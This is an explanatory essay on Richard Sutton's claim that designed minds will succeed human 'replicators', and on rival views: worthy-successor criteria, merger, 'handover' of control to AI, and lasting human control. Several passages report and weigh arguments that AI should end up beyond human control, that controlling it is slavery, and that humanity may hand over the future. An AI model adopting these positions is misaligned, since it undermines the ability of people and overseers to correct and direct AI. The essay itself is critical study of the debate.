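# The claim that design replacing replication is the universe's next great transition

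## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The computer scientist Richard Sutton uses the term "age of design" for a period, which he thinks is just beginning, when the most prominent things in the world are designed and built. It follows the age of replicators, when the most prominent things were living things, which make copies of themselves. The claim is that the universe is passing from the age of replicators into an age in which designed minds design further minds, and that as this happens, power over the future will pass from ordinary humans to artificial intelligence (AI) or to humans whose abilities technology has enlarged. The claim is also that people should welcome this change and may work towards it.

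Sutton made this claim in September 2025 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, where he ranked the change with the formation of stars, planets and life. The slides for his earlier talk, *Creating Human-level AI*, also show the two ages on a timeline that starts at the Big Bang.

### Who Richard Sutton is

Sutton is a professor at the University of Alberta in Canada and one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a way of building programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring them reward. The reward is a signal of how well the program is doing, and the program shifts towards actions that earn more of it, without anyone telling it the right move. The best-known product of the method is AlphaGo, which beat the strongest human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017.

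Sutton and Andrew Barto, his former doctoral advisor, won the 2024 Turing Award for this work. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the award, says it is often called the "Nobel Prize in Computing". The award honours their ideas, mathematics and algorithms. The claim about the universe is a separate philosophical one, and the mathematics of reinforcement learning does not imply it.

Many people outside his specialty know Sutton for his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge in the long run. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he considers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence, because he thinks a real mind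 has to keep learning from its own experience while it is in use. So the designed minds in his claim are mostly not today's chatbots.

After six years as a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind, Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they said they aim to build agents that keep learning from what happens to them instead of from human examples.

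### The terms

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the word "replicator" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) as a more general term than "gene". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives the definition he settled on in 1982: "anything in the universe of which copies are made". This is very broad, and most purposes require a further condition. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that copy themselves, reports Dawkins's distinction between passive replicators and active ones, which influence their own chances of being copied. A good cake recipe is an active replicator, because friends who like the cake copy the recipe. A sheet of paper that a technician happens to pick up to test a photocopier is a passive one, because nothing on the sheet made it more likely to be copied. The replicators that matter here are active, and the gene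 is the standard example. A stretch of DNA that helps its carrier survive and breed ends up in more bodies.

Dawkins called bodies "vehicles" rather than replicators. Replicators produce vehicles, which help them multiply by dealing with the surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two reasons for not counting organisms as replicators. First, sexual reproduction breaks up each parent's combination of genes and forms a new one, so no organism passes on a copy of itself. Second, an organism generally does not pass on changes to its own structure. For example, a dog that has lost a leg still has four-legged puppies.

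Sutton uses "replicator" more loosely. For him humans, animals and plants are all replicators, and he told Patel that replicated things are ones you can copy although "you don't really understand them". His example is parents, who can make a new intelligent being without knowing how intelligence works. Understanding plays no part in Dawkins's definition, so a gene remains a replicator even after biologists understand exactly what it does. In Dawkins's terms, Sutton's age of replicators is an age in which the most prominent things are vehicles that genes have built.

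Sutton uses "design" to mean making something with an understanding of how it works, which lets the maker change it on purpose. A manufacturer can make a kettle boil faster by fitting a stronger heating element, but parents have no similar way to make a child better at arithmetic. Sutton's slides list three things he thinks design can do that biology cannot: use materials that evolution never had, try things out much faster, and escape local minima. A local minimum is a position from which every small step makes things worse, even though a much better position exists further away. Evolution can get stuck in one because it proceeds mostly by small steps, while an engineer can discard the old plan and start again.

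People have long designed things, but Sutton thinks it is new to design things that can themselves design. He expects AIs to design other AIs until everything comes about, as he told Patel, "by design and construction rather than by replication". The claim in the slides is weaker, because there the age of design requires only that designed things be the most prominent ones, so plants, animals and people could go on reproducing.

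Sutton also distinguishes ordinary design from what he calls meta-design, in which people design only general learning methods and leave computation and data to determine the rest of the mind. He favours meta-design for AI. A gardener who trains every branch along a wire is doing ordinary design, while one who prepares the soil, sows the seeds, and lets the plants grow without further shaping is closer to meta-design.

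Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A pocket calculator outdoes any accountant at long division, and AlphaGo outdid every human at Go, but neither is a superintelligence because each is good at only a narrow range of tasks. A superintelligence would be better than the best accountant at accounting and better than the best physicist at physics. Sutton takes his notion of intelligence from John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, who defined it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". So a superintelligence is, more or less by definition, very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are.

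Succession is the passing of power over the future from ordinary humans to AI systems or to augmented humans. An augmented human is someone whose mind has been extended by technology, for instance with an implant that improves memory. A future run by people with implants would therefore count as succession even if no independent AI ever held power. Sutton has allowed for both possibilities for years. *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), a page from Amii, the Alberta institute he advises, describes him urging researchers to understand intelligence well enough "to create (or become)" beings of greater intelligence.

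"Succession" can refer to two different futures. In control succession, humans no longer steer the future, though they may still exist and may live well. In experiential succession, humans no longer exist, and AIs take their place as the beings whose experience matters. Sutton's claim requires only control succession. His slides forecast that AIs "will not all be under our control" and that conventional humans will become less important, but when an interviewer for Sequoia Capital asked whether humans would become irrelevant, he answered, "I don't think that's true at all."

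Successionism is the view that succession to AI is acceptable or desirable. Critics coined the word, and it still carries some of their disapproval. One of them, Jan Kulveit, uses it in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* for ideologies that present the replacement of humanity by AI as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Including "inevitable" makes the term too broad, because people can expect something without approving of it. A shopkeeper, for example, can expect a supermarket chain to drive her out of business and dread it.

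### Four claims in one

Sutton's position is really four claims, and they need different kinds of support:

1. Design is displacing replication, and this is a step of cosmic size.
2. Succession is inevitable.
3. Succession is good.
4. AI researchers may therefore build towards it.

Sutton often states them together. The abstract of his February 2026 lecture, *The future of AI*, presents AI as the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, "in which case" people should embrace it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. That sentence contains a description of cosmic history, a prediction and a recommendation, and only the phrase "in which case" connects the first two to the third.

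The claim about design and replication has two parts. Whether designed things are taking over from self-copying ones is a question for biology and engineering. Whether that would be a step for the universe, rather than just for one planet, depends on whether the universe has such steps. The claim of inevitability is a forecast, which Sutton supports with a four-step argument about politics, science and power. The claim of goodness is a value judgement, which he has stated more strongly at some times than at others. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he expected advanced AI to be an "unalloyed good" in a lecture at the National University of Singapore in June 2025. Three months later, he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and encouraged people to think positively about it. The last claim is about what AI researchers are permitted to do to everybody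 else's future.

A person can accept any one of the four and reject the others. An astronomer might agree that minds designing minds would rank with the origin of life, but expect a nuclear war or a lasting worldwide ban to prevent it. She would then believe that the step is large but not that it is inevitable. She also can't infer from its size whether it would be good. The asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs was a very large event in the history of life, and it was bad for them. The head of a freight company might never have thought about the stages of the universe and still believe that succession is inevitable. He expects every firm to hand its decisions to AI, because firms that refuse will lose to firms that don't, and he expects governments to do the same.

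A person can think succession inevitable without thinking it good. Patel told Sutton that he accepted all four steps of the argument for inevitability, and its conclusion, but not that this was grounds for comfort. Sutton had suggested that people are free to regard AIs as their offspring and take pride in them. Patel replied that kinship guarantees very little, since the Nazis were human, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing power to them. He wanted to know what kind of change it would be before endorsing it. Others go further and think succession both likely and terrible.

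A person can also think succession good but avoidable. They might believe that AIs would govern more wisely and kindly than people ever have, but fear that frightened voters will permanently outlaw them. This person has more reason to campaign than Sutton does, since an inevitable outcome does not need campaigners.

The remaining issue is the "therefore" in the claim about researchers. Getting from "this would be good" to "we may bring it about" requires a further premise about who is entitled to decide. An engineer may be certain, and right, that a new road will benefit a town, and still have no right to demolish houses before the owners and the council have agreed. Sutton shows some awareness of this. He told Patel that change ought to be voluntary and not imposed on people, and he called the point very important. Someone could think the outcome splendid and still find that current researchers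 have not met this condition on how succession may come about.

A person can also accept the permission without the approval. A researcher may think succession would be a great loss and still keep building powerful AI with a clear conscience, because she believes scientists should be free to study what they like or expects less careful people to build it if she stops.

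## Richard Sutton's case for welcoming an age of design

Sutton has made this case in public since at least January 2015, when he was already using the names of the two ages. "Succession" appeared in the title of one of his talks in 2023, and by 2025 he was speaking of stages of the universe. He also became more confident, putting the chance of human-level AI at about 90% in 2015 and calling succession inevitable ten years later. His view that humans have no special right to run the future has hardly changed.

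### The 2015 slides

Sutton presented this version of his case on 3 January 2015 at a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico, according to his own list of talks, which the Korean-language blogger fishpoint reproduced in *Richard Sutton 리처드 서튼 교수가 말하는 AI와의 공존*. He began by defining the arrival of human-level AI as the point when people understand the principles of intelligence well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as themselves. If a company stumbled on a program that could do any job a person can do, but nobody could explain why it worked, the company would not yet have what Sutton was forecasting, because the understanding would be missing.

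Sutton thought such AI was possible because he takes people to be biological machines. In his view, researchers can eventually work out how a machine functions, and it would be odd if they then found nothing to improve. On a separate slide, he said that AI, even if possible, is not inevitable, because humanity might destroy itself first. Otherwise, he expected AI to be too valuable, and the independent actors too many, for anyone to forbid or control it. His estimate of whether AI would arrive was "Very probably, say 90%".

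He also gave what he called an educated guess about when human-level AI would first appear, with a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040, and a 10% chance that it never would. He told his audience to take the possibility into account when planning their careers. The slides also include a graph of the cost of computing power by the roboticist Hans Moravec. If the computing power that $1,000 buys doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100,000-fold from 2015 to 2040.

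In his slides, Sutton projected from the steady improvement of Go programs that a computer would become world champion in 2025, but AlphaGo beat the best players eight or nine years earlier. One board game is weak evidence about human-level AI, though this error is a reason to treat the other dates in the slides as uncertain.

The two ages appear beside a list headed "Milestones in the development of life on Earth":

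| Time, as of 2015 | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 14 billion years ago | Big Bang |
| 4.5 billion years ago | Formation of the Earth and the solar system |
| 3.7 billion years ago | Origin of life, with the first replicators; then DNA and RNA |
| 1.1 billion years ago | Sexual reproduction; then multicellular organisms and nervous systems |
| 1 million years ago | Humans; then culture |
| 100,000 years ago | Language |
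| 10,000 years ago | Agriculture and metal tools |
| 5,000 years ago | Written language |
| 200 years ago | Industrial revolution; then technology |
| 70 years ago | Computers; then nanotechnology |
| "?" | Artificial intelligence; then superintelligence; then "…" |

An ellipsis follows the entry for superintelligence, so the list does not end there. The heading refers to life on Earth, although the first entry is more than nine billion years older than the Earth. Sutton had not yet defined a replicated thing as one that people can copy without understanding it, so only prominence separates the two ages. The slides already contain the two ages and the demand for understanding, but on different pages.

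### The talks of 2023

In 2015 Sutton predicted that human-level AI would change how people work and play and their sense of self, life and death. Amii quotes him making nearly the same prediction in April 2022. As public worry about AI grew in 2023, he turned to answering it.

Sutton gave the talk "AI Narratives" on 26 May 2023 at Upper Bound, Amii's yearly conference in Edmonton. According to fishpoint's notes, he traced the fear of AI to the human history of strong tribes enslaving or massacring weak ones. People expect the same treatment from anything stronger than themselves, so they conclude that they must control AI and make it serve only humans. Sutton rejected that conclusion and expected AI to make the world more interesting, abundant and dynamic.

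The event "AI Alignment and Decentralization" followed in Toronto on 21 June. According to Rifat's report, *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton asked whether the goals of AI systems should always mirror human goals, and called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. He suggested that some AIs might be more like citizens than tools, though he excluded systems such as self-driving cars. He warned that AIs held in an inferior position might eventually assert themselves as humanity's "successors", and he denied that humans are the final or ultimate beings. The other speaker, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, said there are virtually no cases in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed, and said he was looking for approaches that avoid dominance altogether.

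Just over two weeks later, on 7 July, he gave the keynote "AI Succession" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Rifat had reported the word "succession" from Toronto, where it was part of a warning.

Both fishpoint's notes on the May talk and Rifat's report of the June one concern who should hold power and why people fear losing it. Neither mentions replication and design. That half of the case doesn't depend on any view about the history of the universe, so someone who had never heard of replicators could still think that humans are not entitled to rule for ever.

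### From life on Earth to the universe

The older phrase "age of design" reappeared in the title of Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), a recording of Sutton's first large public lecture after he received the Turing Award. He and David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, use "era of experience" for a period in which AI learns from its own interactions with the world and no longer mainly from human data.

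In Singapore on 6 June 2025, Sutton spoke of an "unalloyed good" and called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe". NUS News reported that he thought superintelligent agents were several decades away, and that agents able to design and replicate things without prompting were further off still. On that timetable, minds that design minds would arrive some time after superintelligence.

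By September the lecture had settled into three parts, on the science, politics and philosophical meaning of AI. Sutton gave it in Shanghai on 11 September 2025, at the Inclusion Conference on the Bund. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he again called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's evolution and called for courage and pride, as he does in his 2026 abstract. According to the Chinese newspaper Xinmin (2025), he expected good to come from both superintelligent agents and humans enhanced by superintelligence.

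Sutton made the same three points at the University of California, Los Angeles, on 10 February 2026, in slightly softer wording. He wrote in the abstract that AI "can be viewed as" the inevitable next big step, whereas in Singapore he had said that it is. The softer claim is easier to defend, but it gives people less reason to change how they feel, because they can decline to view AI that way.

Sutton gave his fullest statement of the case to Patel in September 2025, when he named four great stages of the universe. Dust ends up as stars, stars make planets, planets can give rise to life, and life, in the form of humans, is now giving rise to designed entities. Each stage supplies what the next one needs. Rocky planets, for instance, consist largely of elements that earlier stars made. This account leaves out almost everything human that was in the 2015 list. Language, farming, writing and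 industry all fall within the stage of life, and people matter chiefly as the living things that began to design minds.

One advantage a designer has over a parent is speed. Parents wait about twenty years to see how a child's mind turns out, while someone who understood how a mind works could change one part, see what happened, and change it again the following week. Sutton told Patel that understanding intelligence lets people change it "in different ways and at different speeds".

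His own research contains a good example, though he did not offer it as one. An artificial neural network consists of many simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections, called weights. In the abstract of an August 2022 talk, which fishpoint also reproduced, Sutton described how such networks gradually lose the ability to learn. He and his colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of picture. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 78% by the 500th, about the same as a far simpler model. They traced the decline to units that had stopped responding, weights that had grown very large, and a loss of variety among the units. They then changed the learning procedure to reset a small fraction of the least-used units with new random weights at every step, which eliminated the decline, apparently permanently.

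The researchers in this example understood how the network learns but did not need to understand what it had learned. Sutton prefers this because he favours meta-design. In Shanghai on 19 July 2026, he again said that researchers should look for the basic principles of intelligence and leave the agent to discover the regularities of the world, and even to set its own sub-problems, as reported by 胡 (2026) in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*. So when Sutton speaks of a mind "that we do understand", he must mean that its makers understand the principles it works on. They might understand its particular beliefs and habits no better than a parent understands a child's.

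The July address, as 胡 reports it, was about how to build such an agent and did not discuss succession. Sutton did give a new forecast, that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) might take 5, 10 or even 20 more years, which means 2031, 2036 or 2046. The even-odds date of 2040 that he gave in Puerto Rico eleven years earlier is still within that range.

In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that intelligent robots will be digital and easy to copy, so each new one can start from what an earlier one has learned. This seems to conflict with his earlier forecast that design will replace replication. The two are consistent only if replication means copying without understanding, as it does for Sutton. Copied robots would then still belong to the age of design, as long as somebody understood how the original worked.

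### The reasons for welcoming it

Before Sutton discusses how people should feel about succession, he concludes that it is coming, because nobody governs the world as a whole and the most intelligent agents end up with the power. He therefore needs to show only that dread is the wrong response, not that succession is better than a future run by humans, which he thinks is impossible. He mostly does this by taking things that people dread and trying to make them less dreadful.

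His appeal to self-knowledge differs in offering something to look forward to. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he told Patel that finding out what intelligence is would be a great success for science and the humanities. He has made similar claims repeatedly. In 2015 he called it a goal for all mankind, and in the abstract of a February 2016 talk he called it the most important discovery of our age, "perhaps of any age". Sutton (2023) quoted the physicist Richard Feynman's remark, "What I cannot create, I do not understand", and asked whether people who had begun to create intelligence now understood it better. He felt that he did. On this view, people find out whether they understand minds by building one. Anyone who wants that understanding therefore has some reason to want a mind built, but not yet a reason to want it in charge.

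Sutton grants that this is a human-centred reason. He adds that, from the universe's point of view, humans are bringing about a great transition and should be proud of it. Rifat reports that Sutton voiced an earlier form of the idea in Toronto, where he wanted people to celebrate what AIs achieve as an extension of their own civilisation's progress.

This kind of pride is easier if the new minds are family. Sutton thinks people decide whether they are, though he admitted to Patel that he finds this puzzling, because people hold their answer so strongly that it hardly feels like a choice. He has a point about ordinary families, since an adoptive parent decides to count a child as her own and is as proud at the child's graduation as any other parent. He also doesn't think strange values rule out kinship, because children have always had values that seemed odd to their parents and grandparents.

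Another fear is that people will lose something valuable when they lose control. Sutton doubts that most people have much control to lose. They have no say over nuclear weapons and little over the country they live in, so others already control their future. He also thinks those in control have not done very well. He called the present state of the world "pretty bad" and humanity's record far from perfect, although he allowed that it may be the best there has been. He told Patel that how people feel about change depends a lot on how good they think things are now, and he thinks things are bad enough that he is open to change.

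Sutton also rejects the feeling that the future is rightfully ours. In 2015 he gave his audience two steps towards accepting AIs that people do not control. The first was "Lose your sense of entitlement", and the second was to include AIs in their circle of empathy. Ten years later he told Patel that people should avoid the feeling that they were here first and so should always have things their way. He asked how much control one species on one planet ought to have over the whole future. He sees humans as only slightly different from other animals, and said in the same interview that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. If the difference is that small, it is hard to see why it should give humans a permanent right to rule over whatever surpasses them.

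Sutton also worries that people who insist on one future for everyone come into conflict with others who want a different one. He would rather they worked on their own goals and looked after their families, which they can influence.

Sutton's last reason is that people who refuse to share power with beings more intelligent than they are will have to suppress them, which he thinks would be slavery. In 2015 he defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. He argued that slavery is wrong and that it also fails in the long run, because it makes the two sides adversaries, and whoever makes superintelligent slaves will have superintelligent adversaries. He told the conference that "many here are trying to make slavery work". Unlike his other reasons, this one puts people who want lasting control on the moral defensive. By his own definition,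 though, it applies only to an AI that has a will and is working against it, not to one that wants to do the work.

### What he concedes

Sutton accepts that succession could turn out badly, and he told Patel that people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good. This is hard to reconcile with the "unalloyed good" he spoke of three months earlier in his Singapore lecture. According to NUS News, he also said in that lecture that the dangers of AI are the fault of people and not of AI, so he might think that the technology is good but that people may use it badly. Or he may speak more cautiously in a conversation than in a lecture.

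Sutton expressed similar caution in 2015, when he compared AI with other scientific prizes. One was the splitting of the atom, which he noted led to both atomic power and atomic bombs. He called sharing power "the hard problem" and said people would need social, legal, political and cultural mechanisms to make sure it worked out well. Rifat reports that the speakers in Toronto agreed that history has had unforeseen downturns even when technology seemed to be on a fixed upward path, and that culture and individual decisions can therefore matter.

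Patel pressed Sutton on what people should do about the values of their successors, and compared the task to raising children. Parents don't plan a child's career in detail, but they try to bring up someone honest who will refuse to do harm. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but said parents still manage to teach their children well. Sutton accepted that such general principles had a place, and at this point set his condition that change be voluntary.

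If succession is inevitable, it is unclear what this condition can require. People can freely decide whether to have a memory implant or work for a company that an AI runs, but they can't choose whether to live in a world where such companies hold most of the power if that world is coming regardless. Sutton's condition can therefore govern how succession happens to each person, but nobody would be free to refuse succession itself.

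## Other positions: a worthy successor, a merger, and lasting human control

Sutton welcomes succession but does not say what qualities a mind must have before people should welcome it as a successor. Some thinkers agree with him that humans will not rule forever, but care a great deal about what replaces them. Others want humans to merge with the new minds or to stay in charge of them.

### A successor that has to qualify

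Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and valuable that humans would rightly let it determine the future. In *Joscha Bach*, an episode of his podcast The Trajectory, he says the show is about what comes after humans and how people should define and create a worthy successor. He thinks humans can't stay dominant forever, so the real choice is what comes next. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, he told the Wall Street Journal that creatures with opposable thumbs will not hold all moral value until the heat death of the universe.

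Faggella thinks an AI must have both consciousness and autopoiesis to be a worthy successor, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future*, an account in Today's General Counsel of a symposium he held for about 100 people. Consciousness is the capacity to have experiences. If a machine without it ran the galaxy and nobody else were left, nothing would go well or badly for anyone.

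Autopoiesis means self-generation. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word for the way a living cell keeps making its own parts. Faggella wants successors that can uncover new kinds of meaning and value, so for him self-generation has to include finding new things to care about. A conscious being that enjoyed the same pleasant afternoon for a billion years would fail this test, while an unconscious program that kept inventing new kinds of mathematics might pass it but would fail the test of consciousness.

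Faggella says a successor should have more "potentia", the Latin word for power. The seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza used it for a thing's power to act and to keep itself in existence. Faggella uses it for all the abilities life uses to persist, which would include a snail's shell, a hawk's eyes and human language. David Shapiro, who says he used to believe that humans are a stepping stone to machines, understands the word more loosely. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026), he explains it as "the spark of life", with the qualification "as far as I can tell".

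If potentia were only the ability to stay in existence, it would be a poor guide to worth. Bacteria have lasted for billions of years and will probably outlast humans. A hardy machine with no inner life could last even longer, so Faggella also needs the test of consciousness.

Nobody knows how to carry out that test on an AI. At the same symposium, the philosopher Michael Edward Johnson raised a related worry, that people who build AI without understanding consciousness may be making entities they can't control or trust. Anyone who accepts Faggella's conditions therefore has a reason to slow down, since a hurried builder could hand the future to something that feels nothing. Faggella also thinks succession can go wrong, and the topics of his January 2026 interview with the journalist Robert Wright in *AI After Us* (Wright, 2026) include succession scenarios to avoid.

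Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on another of Faggella's symposia, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. The event was invitation-only, and the reporter agreed to name only the keynote speakers. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could be just a tool for people. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. In his own talk, he described consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and said humanity carries it like a torch at present. He asked why people should stand in AI's way if it could carry the flame much further and have kinds of bliss and value that humans can't imagine.

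Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Their presence doesn't show what they or their employers think, as Carson was there too. But a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter over drinks that he would not mind if humans failed to survive. He thought the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learned from human writing. Faggella's standard is stricter because it requires a successor to have experiences, which a program could lack even if it had learned from every book ever written.

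At the symposium that Today's General Counsel covered, the writer Ginevra Davis argued that building human values into AI may be futile. She proposed designing it to pursue values beyond current human understanding, which she calls "cosmic alignment". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an essay in which Davis compares humans to a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. An obvious difficulty with her proposal is that if an AI did something that looked monstrous, people could not tell whether it had found a value they couldn't understand or had gone wrong.

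The economist Robin Hanson sees less need for a special test. He compares AIs with the human descendants people would otherwise have, whose values would also change. A devout villager from the year 1300 would be horrified by a modern city, where shops open on Sundays and many people never pray, but few people now think the villager was entitled to prevent it. Hanson expects the values of the distant future to look just as strange to people today, whether or not the beings who hold them are biological. He regards AIs as descendants too, because they come out of human civilisation and learn from it, and on his account much of the fear of AI is fear of the future.

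The idea of AIs as descendants predates the current debate. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children" and "ourselves in more potent form", in a passage that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Sutton, who used Moravec's graph of computing costs in 2015, says people are free to decide whether AIs are family. Hanson's argument requires less, because it works even on someone who feels no warmth towards AIs, as long as she feels none towards the humans of the year 12,000 either.

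The argument is weaker about the near future. People in 1300 and people today all get hungry, fall in love and grieve for their dead, and this shared biology has limited how far human values can move. An AI need not share any of it. The changes in values since 1300 were also spread over some 25 generations, each of which brought up the next. If AIs took over within twenty years, people now alive would have to live under values strange to them. Hanson can reply that biology won't limit human values for ever, because people will alter it. That is a good reply about the distant future, but it doesn't make a takeover within twenty years less worrying.

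### Growing into the new minds

Sutton counts augmented humans among the possible successors, so a merger of humans and machines would fit his forecast. But supporters of a merger reject the idea of one kind of being stepping aside for another.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who debated Sutton in Toronto in 2023, argues that life's big advances come from joining. His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) gives a central place to symbiosis, in which different organisms live in close partnership, and to symbiogenesis, in which the partners become a single new organism. The standard example is the mitochondrion, which supplies most of a cell's energy. It descends from a free-living bacterium that got inside another cell more than a billion years ago and stayed. Every animal and plant descends from that partnership. Neither partner replaced the other, and together they could do things that neither could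 do alone.

Agüera y Arcas also draws on computer experiments in which he and his colleagues filled a virtual "soup" with short random programs. The computer repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result, which could rewrite its own text, and then separated the halves. Although nobody had written a self-copying program or rewarded copying, programs that copied themselves appeared after a great many rounds and spread. He takes this as a sign that complexity grows when simpler things that already work combine into larger ones. He sees intelligence growing in the same way, from cells to brains to societies, with AI as a further part of the same collective.

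Rifat reports that in the debate Agüera y Arcas liked Sutton's ecological description of technology. He thought it clashed with the habit of equating intelligence with rank and domination, a habit he called patriarchal and blamed for colouring the discussion of AI's dangers. If intelligence consists mostly of fitting together with others, a more intelligent newcomer may become a partner rather than take over.

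His claim in the same debate that smarter beings have virtually never exterminated less smart ones is hard to accept, though. Hunters wiped out Steller's sea cow, a huge, slow relative of the manatee, within about thirty years of European explorers finding it in 1741. They killed the sea cows, which couldn't get away, for food and not out of a wish to dominate them. An AI that wanted only people's land or electricity could harm them in a similar way.

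Mitochondria are also a less encouraging example than they first appear. Free-living bacteria typically have thousands of genes, but a human mitochondrion has only 37, since the rest have been lost or have moved to the cell's nucleus. The cell still needs its mitochondria, but they don't control where the animal goes. A merger of humans and AI could end up like that, with humans inside something much larger that they no longer control. That would be control succession even though no one had been replaced.

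Many supporters of merger have more personal aims. Vox describes transhumanists, who want people to use technology to improve their own species, as hoping for radically longer lives, sharper minds and eventually mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Elon Musk has said he founded the brain-chip company Neuralink to help humanity merge with AI. Shapiro describes a scheme from the physicist Max Tegmark that shows the appeal. In Life 1.0, such as trees and insects, genes fix nearly everything. Life 2.0, which is mostly humans, can learn. Life 3.0 can also redesign its own hardware. Tegmark's example of Life 3.0 is the machine, but transhumanists hope people can become Life 3.0 themselves.

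People who want to merge with AI often dislike successionism. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many of them want posthumans, the beings that come after humans, to be transformed versions of themselves. They want AI to do what they ask so that it can help them merge and upload. Torres thinks this difference matters far less than it seems to, because both groups expect something else to replace the biological species, perhaps very soon.

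Whether Torres is right depends on what a person needs to keep to survive. Someone who gets a memory implant at 40 and remembers her wedding better has plainly survived. Suppose she keeps adding parts until the machine does 99.9% of her thinking. If the remaining 0.1% is what makes her the same person, she has survived. If not, she is gone, and what exists is an AI that began as her. She may never have taken a step that felt like dying. Supporters of merger see that as its great advantage, but Torres could reply that it only makes the loss harder to notice.

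A merger might also leave many people out. A biologist at the New York symposium wanted AI to work out how to combine with humans and then control both its own evolution and theirs. He accepted that only a select group would make it through, so for everyone else the merger would be much the same as replacement.

### Keeping humans in charge

Some people who want humans to stay in charge also want them to stay as they are. Vox puts Pope Leo in this group because his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* describes a duty "to remain profoundly human". On this view, people may use technology to cure disease but not to enhance the species. Vox objects that humans have always changed, and that even farming altered the shape of their jaws. Human control also doesn't require humans to stay the same. If a country voted to allow memory implants, disliked the results, and voted to ban them again, its people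 would have been in charge throughout.

The distinction between control succession and experiential succession helps clarify what defenders of human control are defending. Experiential succession always entails control succession, since people who no longer exist can't control anything, but control succession can happen without experiential succession.

Someone who favours control succession has to think that AIs would make better decisions than people do. A mild version of this view is ordinary. For example, a health service might let an AI that can't be bribed allocate hospital beds, and take the job back if the AI did badly. The strong version is that human judgement should no longer decide the future of the world, or even the course of a person's own life. Someone who favours experiential succession also has to believe that AIs can have experiences that matter, and that a universe containing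 only AIs' experiences could be as good as one with people in it.

The strong version of control succession is now called "handover". Teslo describes it as the hope that humanity will survive but entrust its direction to AI. When she moved to San Francisco in autumn 2026, she found this to be a common idea of a good outcome. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that he didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative for humanity once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying.

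The blogger Scott Alexander has made a more positive case for handing over control. If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it really wanted what is good for them, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. He suggests that people just ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". The argument is strong if one grants the supposition, because such an AI would be wiser than people and as kind as they could wish, so overruling it would probably be a mistake.

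Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, what democracy would mean after a handover, and when most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to it. A patient can change surgeons, and an operation ends, but handing over the world might be impossible to undo, so people would have to be right about the AI the first time.

It is unclear how many people support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community does, and that the share is higher inside AI companies. This estimate is one observer's impression, not a survey result. Williams adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea. Around the end of November 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, denied that he or his company supports handover. Williams doesn't believe him, partly because other leaders at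 Anthropic have been more explicit. The argument has also reached Time, where Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, wrote that machines could soon take over key decisions across global society.

Defenders of human control hold that people may defend their own continuation without proving that it is the best use of the universe, even if AIs would govern better. A family may keep its house even if a stranger proves that he would enjoy the garden more. In the same way, people may want their own lives and their children's to go on simply because these are theirs. On this view, they don't need to answer Faggella's question of whether humans are the best carriers of the flame.

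This principle is attractive, but anyone can invoke it. The founders of an AI company could say that building superintelligence is their goal and that they owe nobody a justification, and an AI that wanted the whole galaxy could argue the same way. The defenders can answer that the right covers only what is already yours, so the family may keep its house but may not take the neighbours'. That answers the AI that wants the galaxy, but it works less well against a gradual loss of power in which AIs buy everything at a fair price without violating anyone's rights. It also leaves open how much of the future belongs to present-day humans, whose claim to distant stars is much less clear than a family's claim to its house.

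Defenders of human control can also agree with Sutton, who conceded to Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. They can add that the options should include a future in which humans stay in charge. They don't believe that people will always be unable to coordinate.

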